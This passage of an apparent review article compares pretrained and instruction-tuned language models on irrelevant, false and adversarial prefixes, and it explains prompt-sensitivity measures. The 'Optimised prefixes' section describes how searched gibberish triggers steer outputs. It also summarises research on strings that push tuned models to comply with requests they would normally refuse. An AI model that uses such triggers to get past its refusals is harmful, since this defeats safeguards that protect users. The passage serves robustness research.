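The distractor's score rose about as much in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B as in the pretrained one. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the only one of the five models tested whose score for the correct answer did not fall after an irrelevant statement. Niu and colleagues describe it as an exception for random words too, but their figures show that the correct answer's score fell by 0.95 logits, nearly as much as in the pretrained version.

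The increase after an irrelevant statement may have little to do with resisting distraction. Without a prefix, the tuned model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the pretrained one, perhaps because it tends to start a new sentence instead of completing the given one. A plain statement of fact may make a short completion more likely in a way that a stray word does not. The study included only one tuned model, so the result may not apply to other model families.

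### Own responses and opinions

Gemma improved less than the other two families because of one condition, in which the prefix was the model's own response to the same question. That prefix lowered the tuned version's accuracy from 80.8 to 53.2 per cent. Without that condition, tuning reduced Gemma's average accuracy loss by about three quarters, from 38.6 to 9.2 points.

Copying can't explain this exception, because the copied responses would have been right about 81 per cent of the time. The tuned model must often have written something else. It may have treated the question as already answered and moved on to a comment or a correction, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm this. Tuned Llama and Mistral didn't have this problem.

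Liu and Chu also used 130 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The prefix was an opinion about a different survey question. For example, a statement against having immigrants as neighbours came before "How important is family in your life?" A program compared each response with a supporting and an opposing statement to determine which side the model had taken. Liu and Chu then counted how often the model took the same side with and without the prefix.

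Tuning had mixed effects with unhelpful prefixes. In a simple average over all the conditions, agreement fell after tuning from 77 to 71 per cent in Gemma, but rose from 73 to 74 in Llama and from 73 to 80 in Mistral. Gemma's decline again came from the condition with its own responses. Without that condition for any model, agreement rose after tuning in all three families, from 69 to 73 per cent in Gemma, from 65 to 67 in Llama and from 64 to 74 in Mistral.

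These gains are modest compared with those on factual questions. Tuned Llama did worse than its pretrained version in one case, with agreement falling from 72 to 68 per cent when an opposing opinion came before a question on which the model had originally taken the supporting side. Many survey questions have no firm answer for a model to maintain, and some apparent changes of side are probably errors in the automatic classification.

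### Switching off the shared heads

To test whether copying causes the loss of accuracy, Liu and Chu looked for entrainment heads in all six models. They trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on bare questions. They then selected the heads that at least eight masks switched off, which made up 2 to 4 per cent of each model's heads.

Switching off these shared heads roughly halved entrainment in both pretrained and tuned models, reducing it by about 0.9 nats on average. Switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The masks for individual relations removed nearly all entrainment, but they lowered accuracy on bare questions by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads. Most of the loss in accuracy from switching off the shared heads was in the pretrained models, including a fall of 8.7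 points in Gemma.

Switching off the shared heads raised accuracy in five of the six models when the prefix was a true statement about another entity. Tuned Llama rose from 77.7 to 82.2 per cent, close to its score of 82.8 without a prefix, and tuned Gemma recovered more than half of its loss. Copying therefore seems to cause much of the small loss that remains in these two tuned models.

By contrast, pretrained Gemma's accuracy with the prefix rose only from 7.8 to 9.3 per cent, far below the 61.5 per cent it reached without a prefix. Switching off random heads raised it slightly more, to 10.4 per cent. Its entrainment had fallen by nearly half, so copying can't be the main reason the prefix lowered its accuracy so much.

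This experiment also roughly shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions. It used the same kind of prefix as the first experiment but paired different facts and questions. Pretrained Llama lost about 20 points instead of 35, and all three tuned models still lost less than their pretrained versions.

In a separate comparison of 20 models from four families, Liu and Chu found that entrainment by true statements and by opinions falls as models grow. On the survey questions, entrainment fell from 3.91 nats per token in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in one with 32 billion parameters. The scaling study by Kukreja and colleagues also found that entrainment by true statements about another entity falls with size. For false statements, it found a steep fall, while Liu and Chu found a slight rise.

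The difference may come from how the effect was measured. Kukreja and colleagues tracked the logit of one wrong answer, while Liu and Chu averaged over a whole sentence, including words such as "is part of" that are neither true nor false. Liu and Chu also found that an opinion's effect on other responses grows with model size. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a supporting opinion on one question raised the log-probability of a supporting answer to the next by 0.06 nats per token, compared with 0.27 in the largest. They suggest that small models mostly repeat exact words, while large ones pick up more of the topic and style.

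### A changed answer or a changed reading of the task

A prefix can lower a pretrained model's accuracy by leading the model to a different answer, or by making it stop treating the text as a question to answer. After "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?", the model might continue with more questions, as in a school exercise. String matching would mark this output wrong even if the model would complete "Tokyo is in" with "Japan".

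Pretrained Gemma's results support the second explanation. Its accuracy was 7.6 per cent after a true statement about another entity and 29.3 per cent after a false statement about the entity in the question. If the prefixes had lowered accuracy by suggesting a wrong answer, the false statement should have lowered it more.

The results for pretrained Llama-3.1-8B also suggest that much of its drop in accuracy comes from a change in how it interprets the prompt. Niu and colleagues found that adding true statements about another entity raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.39 to 0.47. Liu and Chu used the same model, dataset and kind of statement, but found that accuracy fell from 79 to 45 per cent. The main difference is that Niu and colleagues' prompts were unfinished sentences or questions with the answer already begun, such as "What country is it in? It is in", so the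 model only had to supply the next word. The knowledge was evidently still available, but the model often failed to use it when generating free text.

Liu and Chu's probabilities for Llama are consistent with this. Both true and false statements raised the average log-probability of the right answer and made the response the model had given to the question alone less likely.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories influence decisions that should follow fixed rules. The pretrained version of Qwen3 8B gave no valid structured answer in 68.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for two instruction-tuned models. The study concludes that robustness to such stories comes from instruction tuning. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because failing to give a decision is different from being swayed by the story, and the tuned models came from other families.

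Some of the loss must still come from changed answers. False statements lowered accuracy more than true ones did, by 22 points in pretrained Llama and 16 points in pretrained Mistral. A general failure to recognise the question would not produce that difference. Counting wrong answers and non-answers separately would show how much each contributes to the loss.

Instruction-tuned models can also respond as if given a different task. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested six instruction-following models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B. They kept only questions that a model had already answered correctly, then added one to four unrelated passages. If a question asked about one person's occupation, the passages might give the occupations of other people. The multiple-choice questions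 included "unknown" as an option.

Although the models were instructed to combine the passages with their own knowledge, five of the six chose "unknown" about half the time or more on one set of factual questions. The table shows how this changed with firmer instructions.

| Model | Combine both sources | Passages insufficient, use own knowledge | First write out own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
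| OpenAI o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 50.4% | 23.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 2-7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

The passages were unrelated in every column, so in most cases the models could still recall the answer and had not replaced it with another. They seem to have treated the passages as the only permitted source. Cheng and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning encourages this, because it trains models to answer either from a supplied text or from memory, but not to combine the two. They did not test pretrained versions, so this remains a guess.

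### Tests with a fixed answer format

If tuned models do better mainly because they recognise the task, their advantage should shrink when the prompt makes the task obvious. An early comparison by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, fits this prediction. They added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, just before the final question. In a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, for example, the extra sentence compares the age of Claire's father with Jessica's.

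The study tested two models on 4,000 versions of 100 problems, made by adding different extra sentences. The models were code-davinci-002, from OpenAI's Codex series, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Both received a worked example that showed what kind of text to produce. The example either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or first split the problem into smaller questions (least-to-most).

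| Worked example | Model | Original problems solved | Solved with an extra sentence | Ratio | Solved with every extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | code-davinci-002 | 95.0% | 72.4% | 0.76 | 6% |
| Chain of thought | text-davinci-003 | 80.0% | 68.4% | 0.85 | 9% |
| Least-to-most | code-davinci-002 | 94.0% | 77.5% | 0.82 | 18% |
| Least-to-most | text-davinci-003 | 81.0% | 76.3% | 0.94 | 5% |

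The tuned model kept more of its original accuracy, but the ratio probably overstates how well it held up. It had failed about 20 of the original problems, so it had more chances to solve a previously missed problem when the extra sentence was added. On the stricter measure in the last column, the tuned model did slightly better with one of the two worked examples and much worse with the other.

It had particular trouble with sentences that mentioned relatives or neighbours of the people in the problem. Telling the models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information helped both, but with chain of thought, code-davinci-002 gained more (5.4 points) than text-davinci-003 (2.9).

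A recent test with matched pairs found that tuned models were more sensitive. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 1,000 tokens of invented words, made from random letters, before 500 MMLU questions. They started each response with the words "Correct Answer:" and read off the probability of the right option letter, so a pretrained model could not wander off into other text. For each question they calculated

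change = average P(right option | prefix, question) − P(right option | question)

where the average is over ten prefixes. Their instability score is the average size of this change, ignoring its sign, so gains and losses don't cancel out. They also report the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Average probability of right option | Average change | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
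|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, pretrained | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tuned | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, pretrained | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, tuned | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

The instruction-tuned Gemma's average hardly changed, but the correct option lost about 41 points on the tenth of questions affected most. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 through training. Supervised instruction tuning changed its accuracy modestly but made the model much less stable, and training on preference pairs then raised both accuracy and instability.

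One possible reason is that tuning makes a model's probabilities more extreme. Suppose a question has two options, and a prefix changes the right one's lead from 0.5 logits to −0.5. Its probability falls from 0.62 to 0.38. If tuning had multiplied all the logits by four, the lead would change from 2 to −2 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. Instability would more than triple, although the prefix would reverse the order of the options in both cases. The prompts also differed, since the tuned models received their own chat templates and pretrained models without a template received plain role labels.

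Copying is an unlikely cause because the invented words have little in common with the questions or answers. Larger commercial models also keep a stable average accuracy while their individual answers change. With 10,000 tokens of invented words and no extended reasoning, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four benchmarks, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 4 to 12 points. Mistral-Large-3's accuracy on its worst-affected tenth fell by 53 points on one benchmark. The affected questions differed between models, and on the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro the average correlation between models was zero.

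### Irrelevant words in free text

Tuned models also seem more sensitive when the prompt has no right answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave models prompts such as "He likes yellow. He works as a", which GPT-4o completed with "school bus driver". They call this kind of influence semantic leakage. For 109 such prompts, they compared the completion with one for the same prompt without the added word ("yellow"), and checked which was closer in meaning to that word. If the word had no influence, the first completion should be closer half the time.

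| Model | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

Leakage was higher after tuning in all five pairs, though the difference for Llama-2-13B was not statistically significant. Two other similarity measures also showed an increase. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) reports that irrelevant emotional wording also generally leaked more in tuned models, although Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct leaked 8 per cent less than its pretrained version.

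It's debatable whether this is a fault. Somebody who tells an assistant that a character likes yellow may well expect the colour to matter, and Gonen and colleagues accept that leakage isn't necessarily bad. Pretrained models may score lower partly because their completions are more random, which would bring their leakage rate closer to 50 per cent. In the Llama models, leakage was highest with greedy decoding and generally fell as the temperature rose. If tuning concentrates probability on fewer continuations, it could increase leakage in much the same way as lowering the temperature does.

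## False and adversarial prefixes before and after instruction tuning

A false prefix contradicts something the model may have learned in pretraining. In a knowledge-conflict test, researchers put a statement such as "The capital of Russia is Tokyo" before a question about Russia's capital and check whether the model answers Tokyo or Moscow. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, summarise the results as a contextual reliance rate (CRR):

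CRR = prompts on which the model gives the prefix's answer / all conflict prompts

If a model receives 100 of these prompts and gives the false answer 60 times, the true one 30 times and some other response 10 times, its CRR is 0.60. If training lowers the CRR to 0.40, the model hasn't necessarily given 20 more right answers, because it may have declined to answer or named a third city.

A high rate is also hard to interpret if the model gets the fact wrong even without a false statement in the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) asked models about book authors without any false statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of them correctly, so a false statement would have had no correct answer to replace.

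### Short falsehoods and falsehoods with evidence

Pandere and colleagues measured the CRR of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They used ParaConflict, a dataset that pairs facts with false alternatives, and kept the facts whose true and false answers are each a single token. This left 764 facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, most of them about which sport an athlete plays. They did not check whether the models knew the facts. Both versions of each model received the same text, without a chat template.

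Each falsehood came in two forms. The short form was a single false sentence, such as one saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball, followed by the same sentence without its last word. The longer form added invented evidence. For the falsehood about Tokyo, it cited a Russian government website and a royal palace in the city. The table shows the CRR for each form.

| Model | Short, pretrained | Short, tuned | With evidence, pretrained | With evidence, tuned |
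|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Instruction tuning lowered reliance on short false statements by 41 to 50 percentage points. At least in Gemma, most of this drop came from the model giving the true answer instead. The number of prompts on which Gemma gave neither the true nor the false answer rose from 0 to 48 after tuning, which accounts for only about 5 of the 50 points.

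Pretraining encourages a model to repeat what the text has just said. Instruction tuning may weaken this tendency, and so reduce reliance on a false prefix, because it rewards correct answers. But tuning also trains models to follow the user, which could increase that reliance.

When the false claim came with evidence, even the tuned models nearly always accepted it. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning protects models against unsupported contradictions but not against well-written misinformation. Their test can't show that the evidence caused the models to accept the claim, though, because the longer passages also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question-and-answer line.

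Repetition alone can have a large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Pythia models the same short false statement twice, the models preferred the false answer in 85 to 97 per cent of cases, regardless of their size. Nobody seems to have run this test on tuned models.

A ceiling effect also partly explains why the difference between pretrained and tuned models nearly disappears. With evidence, pretrained Llama failed to follow the passage on about 13 of 764 prompts and tuned Llama on about 35. Tuning therefore reduced the odds of following it by a factor of 2.8, compared with 5.8 for short statements. This effect is hard to see in the CRR because both versions followed the passage so often.

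### The same attention heads before and after tuning

The study also examined whether tuning gives a model new mechanisms for resolving conflicts between the prefix and what it learned in training. Earlier research had found that some attention heads, called context heads, promote the answer in the prefix, while others, called memory heads, promote the answer learned in training. Many heads do both to some degree.

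Pandere and colleagues scored each head by how strongly a small change in its output would affect the false answer's lead over the true one. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads in the two versions of each model using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Sharing nine heads gives an index of 9/11, or 0.82, and sharing eight gives 8/12, or 0.67.

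For short false statements, the lists shared eight heads in Llama and nine each in Qwen and Gemma. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that an index above 0.6 would count as "gating", in which tuning keeps the same heads but changes how strongly they act, and an index below 0.3 as "rewiring". All three families were above 0.6, so they counted as gating.

The connections between heads changed more. Among the 50 most important connections, the index was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. The index also depends on how many connections are counted. Qwen's was 0.67 for the top ten and 0.35 for the top thousand, so the study is less convincing about the connections than about the heads.

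The researchers checked whether the five main context heads affect the answer by replacing their output with its average value. The table shows how much the CRR changed.

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned | Five random heads, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.31 | −0.10 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −0.41 | −0.12 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.83 | −0.34 | 0.00 |

The smaller changes in the tuned models are unsurprising, since these models already followed the prefix less often. Suppressing five memory heads raised the CRR by 0.04 to 0.25, but in Llama, suppressing some random sets of heads raised it at least as much.

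This is good evidence that the same heads are involved before and after tuning, at least in small models and for facts with one-token answers. It doesn't explain why the CRR fell so much. The average head score moved by less than 0.05 in every family, on a scale from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head.

### Other models and other wordings

Liu and Chu's false statements also lower accuracy less in tuned models than in pretrained ones, but not always. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on ParaConflict, again without chat templates. They measured how often a model gave the answer it had learned in training, so a rise means less reliance on the false statement. The table shows the change in this rate from the pretrained version, in percentage points, averaged over the available model sizes.

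| Facts | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | +41.4 | −13.8 | −10.0 |
| Official languages | +10.0 | −18.1 | −31.8 |
| Book authors | +38.0 | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| All six kinds | +20.9 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

Ministral-3 Instruct, like the models in *Rewired or Gated?*, became more resistant to false statements, while Qwen3 became less resistant. The test may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage, because it allowed only ten tokens and these models normally write out their reasoning first.

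The result for Qwen3 seems to contradict the one for Qwen-2.5, but the studies also used different prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues used a question-and-answer format, while Pandere and colleagues used an unfinished sentence. In the question-and-answer format, the tuned Qwen3-14B never preferred the true capital after a false statement about a country's capital. It preferred the true capital in 71 per cent of cases when the prompt instead ended with "The capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country, and in 95 per cent when "Of course" came before those words. A test with one format therefore can't establish how readily a model accepts falsehoods.

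Irrelevant text can also change the effect of a false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the statement and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 28 percentage points in the tuned Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the pretrained Ministral-3 3B.

### Why chat models seem both obedient and stubborn

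Studies of false context have produced very different figures. In one by Longpre and colleagues (2021), models kept their learned answer about 47 per cent of the time when a passage named the wrong person or place. In another by Xie and colleagues (2024), they followed fluent false passages about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that results like these differ because researchers have studied three situations, or regimes, without distinguishing them:

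- The model sees only the false document. How often it follows the document depends mainly on how coherent the document is.
- The model has already given its own answer when the document contradicts it. The outcome depends mainly on how well the model knows the fact.
- The instructions say whether to use the document or the model's own knowledge. The outcome depends mainly on the instructions.

Jeripity Venkata gave five instruction-tuned models false one-sentence statements about 450 facts, such as who directed a film, and divided the facts into three groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer for the least and most viewed groups. The last column comes from a separate test of 100 facts.

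| Model | Statement alone: obscure | Statement alone: famous | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
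| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the instructions said to use only the document, every model gave the false answer every time. The same model can therefore give the false answer always or only a minority of the time, depending on the instructions. This is the strongest support for the framework, although the instructions to use the model's own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors.

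The framework is less successful at explaining the disagreement between Longpre and Xie. In both sets of results the model is given only the document, so the explanation depends on the documents' coherence, which Jeripity Venkata's experiment didn't vary. All the false statements in that experiment were single sentences without evidence, yet four of the five models followed them at least 94 per cent of the time in every group, so a model evidently doesn't need a fluent passage to follow a false statement. *Rewired or Gated?* compared short statements with longer passages and found a large difference, but repetition may have caused some of it.

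The results for models that had already answered may also have other explanations. The second message began with a statement that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more careful. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of these cases and kept its own answer in only about a fifth. Gemini hardly resisted, and Llama already resisted false statements about famous facts before it had given an answer.

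Answering first lowered the overall rate by only about 14 points in Claude and GPT-5.5, while the five models' rates in that situation ranged from 53 to 96 per cent. This counts against Jeripity Venkata's further conclusion that the regime matters more than the choice of model. The paper's discussion of safety also overstates how easily GPT-5.5 gives up well-known facts, because it quotes the figure for obscure facts, 94.6 per cent.

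All five models were tuned, so the study can't show what tuning changed. It does show how much a CRR depends on the test. The tuned models in *Rewired or Gated?* followed short false statements only 22 to 37 per cent of the time, while these chat models nearly always did. Differences between the models may explain part of this, but the task probably matters too. Someone who sends a chat model a statement and then a question may want an answer based on the statement, whereas giving a model an unfinished sentence to complete doesn't imply such a request.

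Even explicit instructions don't remove the influence of false context. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictory passages lowered accuracy on tasks that required only the model's own knowledge, and that plausible passages lowered it more than implausible ones. According to Jeripity Venkata, highly plausible passages reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on these tasks in that study from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent.

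### Optimised prefixes

Optimised prefixes are adversarial prefixes, often gibberish, that a program finds by searching for tokens that make a chosen output likely.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for strings that would trigger a specific output when added to almost any input. One of their tasks was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. On pairs where it does, adding a single word to the second sentence reduced accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 per cent. With the word "nobody", one model classified more than 99 per cent of these pairs as contradictions. The researchers attribute such failures partly to biases in the training data. Their triggers also worked on models they had not used in the search.

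These were mostly small classifiers rather than large language models. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) later tested the pretrained models Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short extracts from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and called the target reachable if some prefix of at most ten tokens made it the model's most probable next token.

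The token that actually came next in the extract was reachable more than 97 per cent of the time. The 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability were reachable at least 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, they could reach 46 per cent of them in Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens needed a prefix of four tokens or fewer.

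All these figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prefix exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what a prefix can do, for a single attention layer but not for a whole network. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output too far from the target, no prefix of a given length can correct it, though longer prefixes can correct larger differences.

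The prefixes are easier to explain than they look. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied strings that make a model produce a particular continuation. With Pythia-6.9B, they could remove about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. The last token was usually a natural lead-in to the continuation, and some of the others were loosely related to it in meaning. Ordinary prompts behaved similarly, and they could remove 61 per cent of those tokens on average. They also found such strings for OLMo-7B and its tuned version.

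Research on tuned models has mostly examined whether optimised strings can make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that strings optimised on one model often failed on another, even within the same family. Models trained on preferences were much more resistant than those with only supervised tuning. All 13 models were tuned, and the test would make little sense for a pretrained model, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

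There seems to be no published study that measures how easily optimised prefixes make matched pretrained and instruction-tuned models give wrong answers. The closest evidence is a side result in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025). They searched for strings that would make a model respond as it does to an ordinary prompt, and kept those whose effect was close enough, measured by KL divergence. The table shows the share of 1,200 prompts for which they kept a string.

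| Model | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 96% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 90% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 95% | 90% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 89% | 93% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74% | 57% |

The share fell after tuning in five pairs and rose in three. The two Qwen models changed by far the most. This is weak evidence about resistance to attack, because the strings only had to reproduce the model's normal responses. Those responses also differ between the pretrained and tuned versions, and some may be easier to reproduce than others.

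### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Even if tuning makes a model less sensitive to most false prefixes, an attacker may still find one that works. Let *d*(*c*) be the harm done by prefix *c*, such as how often it produces a wrong answer. For a set of *n* prefixes,

average sensitivity = (1/*n*) Σ *d*(*c*)

worst-case sensitivity = max *d*(*c*)

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Gemma's CRR, averaged over the short and long forms of the falsehood, fell from 0.93 before instruction tuning to 0.68 after it. For the more damaging form, it fell only from 0.997 to 0.992.

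With a larger set of prefixes, the worst case can rise while the average falls. Suppose each of 100 prefixes makes a pretrained model wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that after tuning, 99 of them have no effect and the last makes the model wrong 90 per cent of the time. The average error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent, while the worst case rises from 10 per cent to 90 per cent.

Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁸ different ten-token prefixes. Even if billions of them always produced a wrong answer, they would have no noticeable effect on the average, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them. A low worst case guarantees a low average, because the average can't exceed the worst case, but the reverse isn't true.

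The average and the worst case also require different methods. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the average, but finding the worst case takes a search, and a model that withstands one search may fail against a better one.

The most harmful prompts also tend to differ between models. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared prompts reworded without changing their meaning. The same wording was the worst for every Llama model in only 2 per cent of cases, and for every Gemma model in 13 per cent. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored only 9 per cent with the worst. Testing a tuned model on the prefixes that most harmed its pretrained version would therefore probably make tuning look more protective than it is. A fair comparison needs a separate search for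 harmful prefixes on each version, with the same amount of computing power.

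## Whether instruction-tuned models vary less when a prompt is reworded

Some studies found that the answers of instruction-tuned models vary more than those of their pretrained versions when a prompt is reworded, while others found the opposite. The studies reworded prompts in different ways and used different measures of variation, and both choices affect the result.

### Indices that count right answers

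The simplest measures use only accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60, 70 and 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly with three prompts that mean the same thing. The spread, or the highest accuracy minus the lowest, is 20 points. Sclar and colleagues used it for prompt formats. The standard deviation is 10 points and, unlike the spread, doesn't tend to grow as researchers test more prompts.

Both indices miss changes that cancel out across questions. Suppose a model gets only the first of two questions right with one prompt, and only the second with another. Its accuracy is 50 per cent either way, so the spread is zero even though both answers depend on the prompt. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Frederic Sadrieh compared the gap between the best and worst prompt for a whole dataset with the average gap for a single question. The dataset gap was 54 per cent smaller on average, so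 a spread in accuracy misses more than half of the variation in individual answers.

PromptSensiScore avoids this problem by comparing answers one question at a time. Zhuo and colleagues introduced it in *ProSA* (2024), and Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give the formula. For one question, it is

score = pairs of prompts where one answer is right and the other wrong / all pairs of prompts

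and the index is the average over all questions. Twelve prompts make 66 pairs. If a model is right with nine of them and wrong with three, 27 pairs disagree and the score is 0.41. The highest possible score with 12 prompts is 0.55, when the model is right with exactly half of them.

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (2025), by Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, defines two indices for classification tasks that look at which label the model chose, not just whether it was right. One of them, sensitivity, can be computed without knowing the right label. It is the entropy of the labels a model gives one example across different wordings, scaled so that the maximum is 1. If there are four possible labels and the model gives A for half of the wordings and B for the other half, the sensitivity is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5.

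The consistency index compares two examples that have the same correct label. It is 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of labels the model gives them across wordings, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If the model labels one example A with every wording and the other A with only half of them, the consistency is 0.5. A model can have both low sensitivity and low consistency if rewording never changes the label it gives an example, but it gives different labels to examples that share a correct label.

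### POSIX

None of these indices registers a change in probability that leaves the answer the same. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore compare the probabilities of the model's own responses. The model first produces a response *y*ⱼ to each of *N* prompts *x*ⱼ with the same meaning. The index for this set of prompts is

ψ = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) × |log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) − log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)|

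where *L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in the response. In words, it is the average change in a response's log-probability per token when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. POSIX is the average of ψ over many sets of prompts.

Take a multiple-choice question with two wordings, and suppose the model's response is a single letter.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(B) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
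| P(C) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Response | B | C |

The log-probability of B changes by |ln(0.4/0.8)| = 0.69, and that of C by |ln(0.1/0.5)| = 1.61. Dividing their sum by *N*(*N* − 1) = 2 gives 1.15. If P(C) had risen only to 0.3, the model would have answered B both times. The index would then have been 0.69, while every index based on changes in accuracy would have been zero.

POSIX does not depend on whether answers are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence to every wording scores zero. It also works for long responses, but it can count differences in style. If a model answers "Berlin" to one wording and "The capital is Berlin" to another, each response may be improbable after the other wording, so the index can be high even though the two answers mean the same thing.

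### An index of interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at how combinations of words in a question contribute to the answer. They mask some of the words and calculate the log-odds of the right answer from the rest. An interaction is the effect that a set of words has together, beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. For two words it is

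*I*(lay, eggs) = *v*(lay, eggs) − *v*(lay) − *v*(eggs) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is the log-odds when only those words are visible. If the four values were 2.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0, the interaction would be 1.3. Adding up the interactions of all possible sets gives back the log-odds for the complete question, apart from a constant.

One of their questions asks which of several animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt reduced the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

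The index, called IPS, divides the change in each important interaction by the average of its two absolute sizes, then averages the results. The first interaction above contributes 0.03. The second contributes 2, the highest possible value, as does any interaction that changes sign. Qin and colleagues first rescale the interactions by the largest one for each prompt, so a model doesn't get a higher score just because its log-odds are more extreme.

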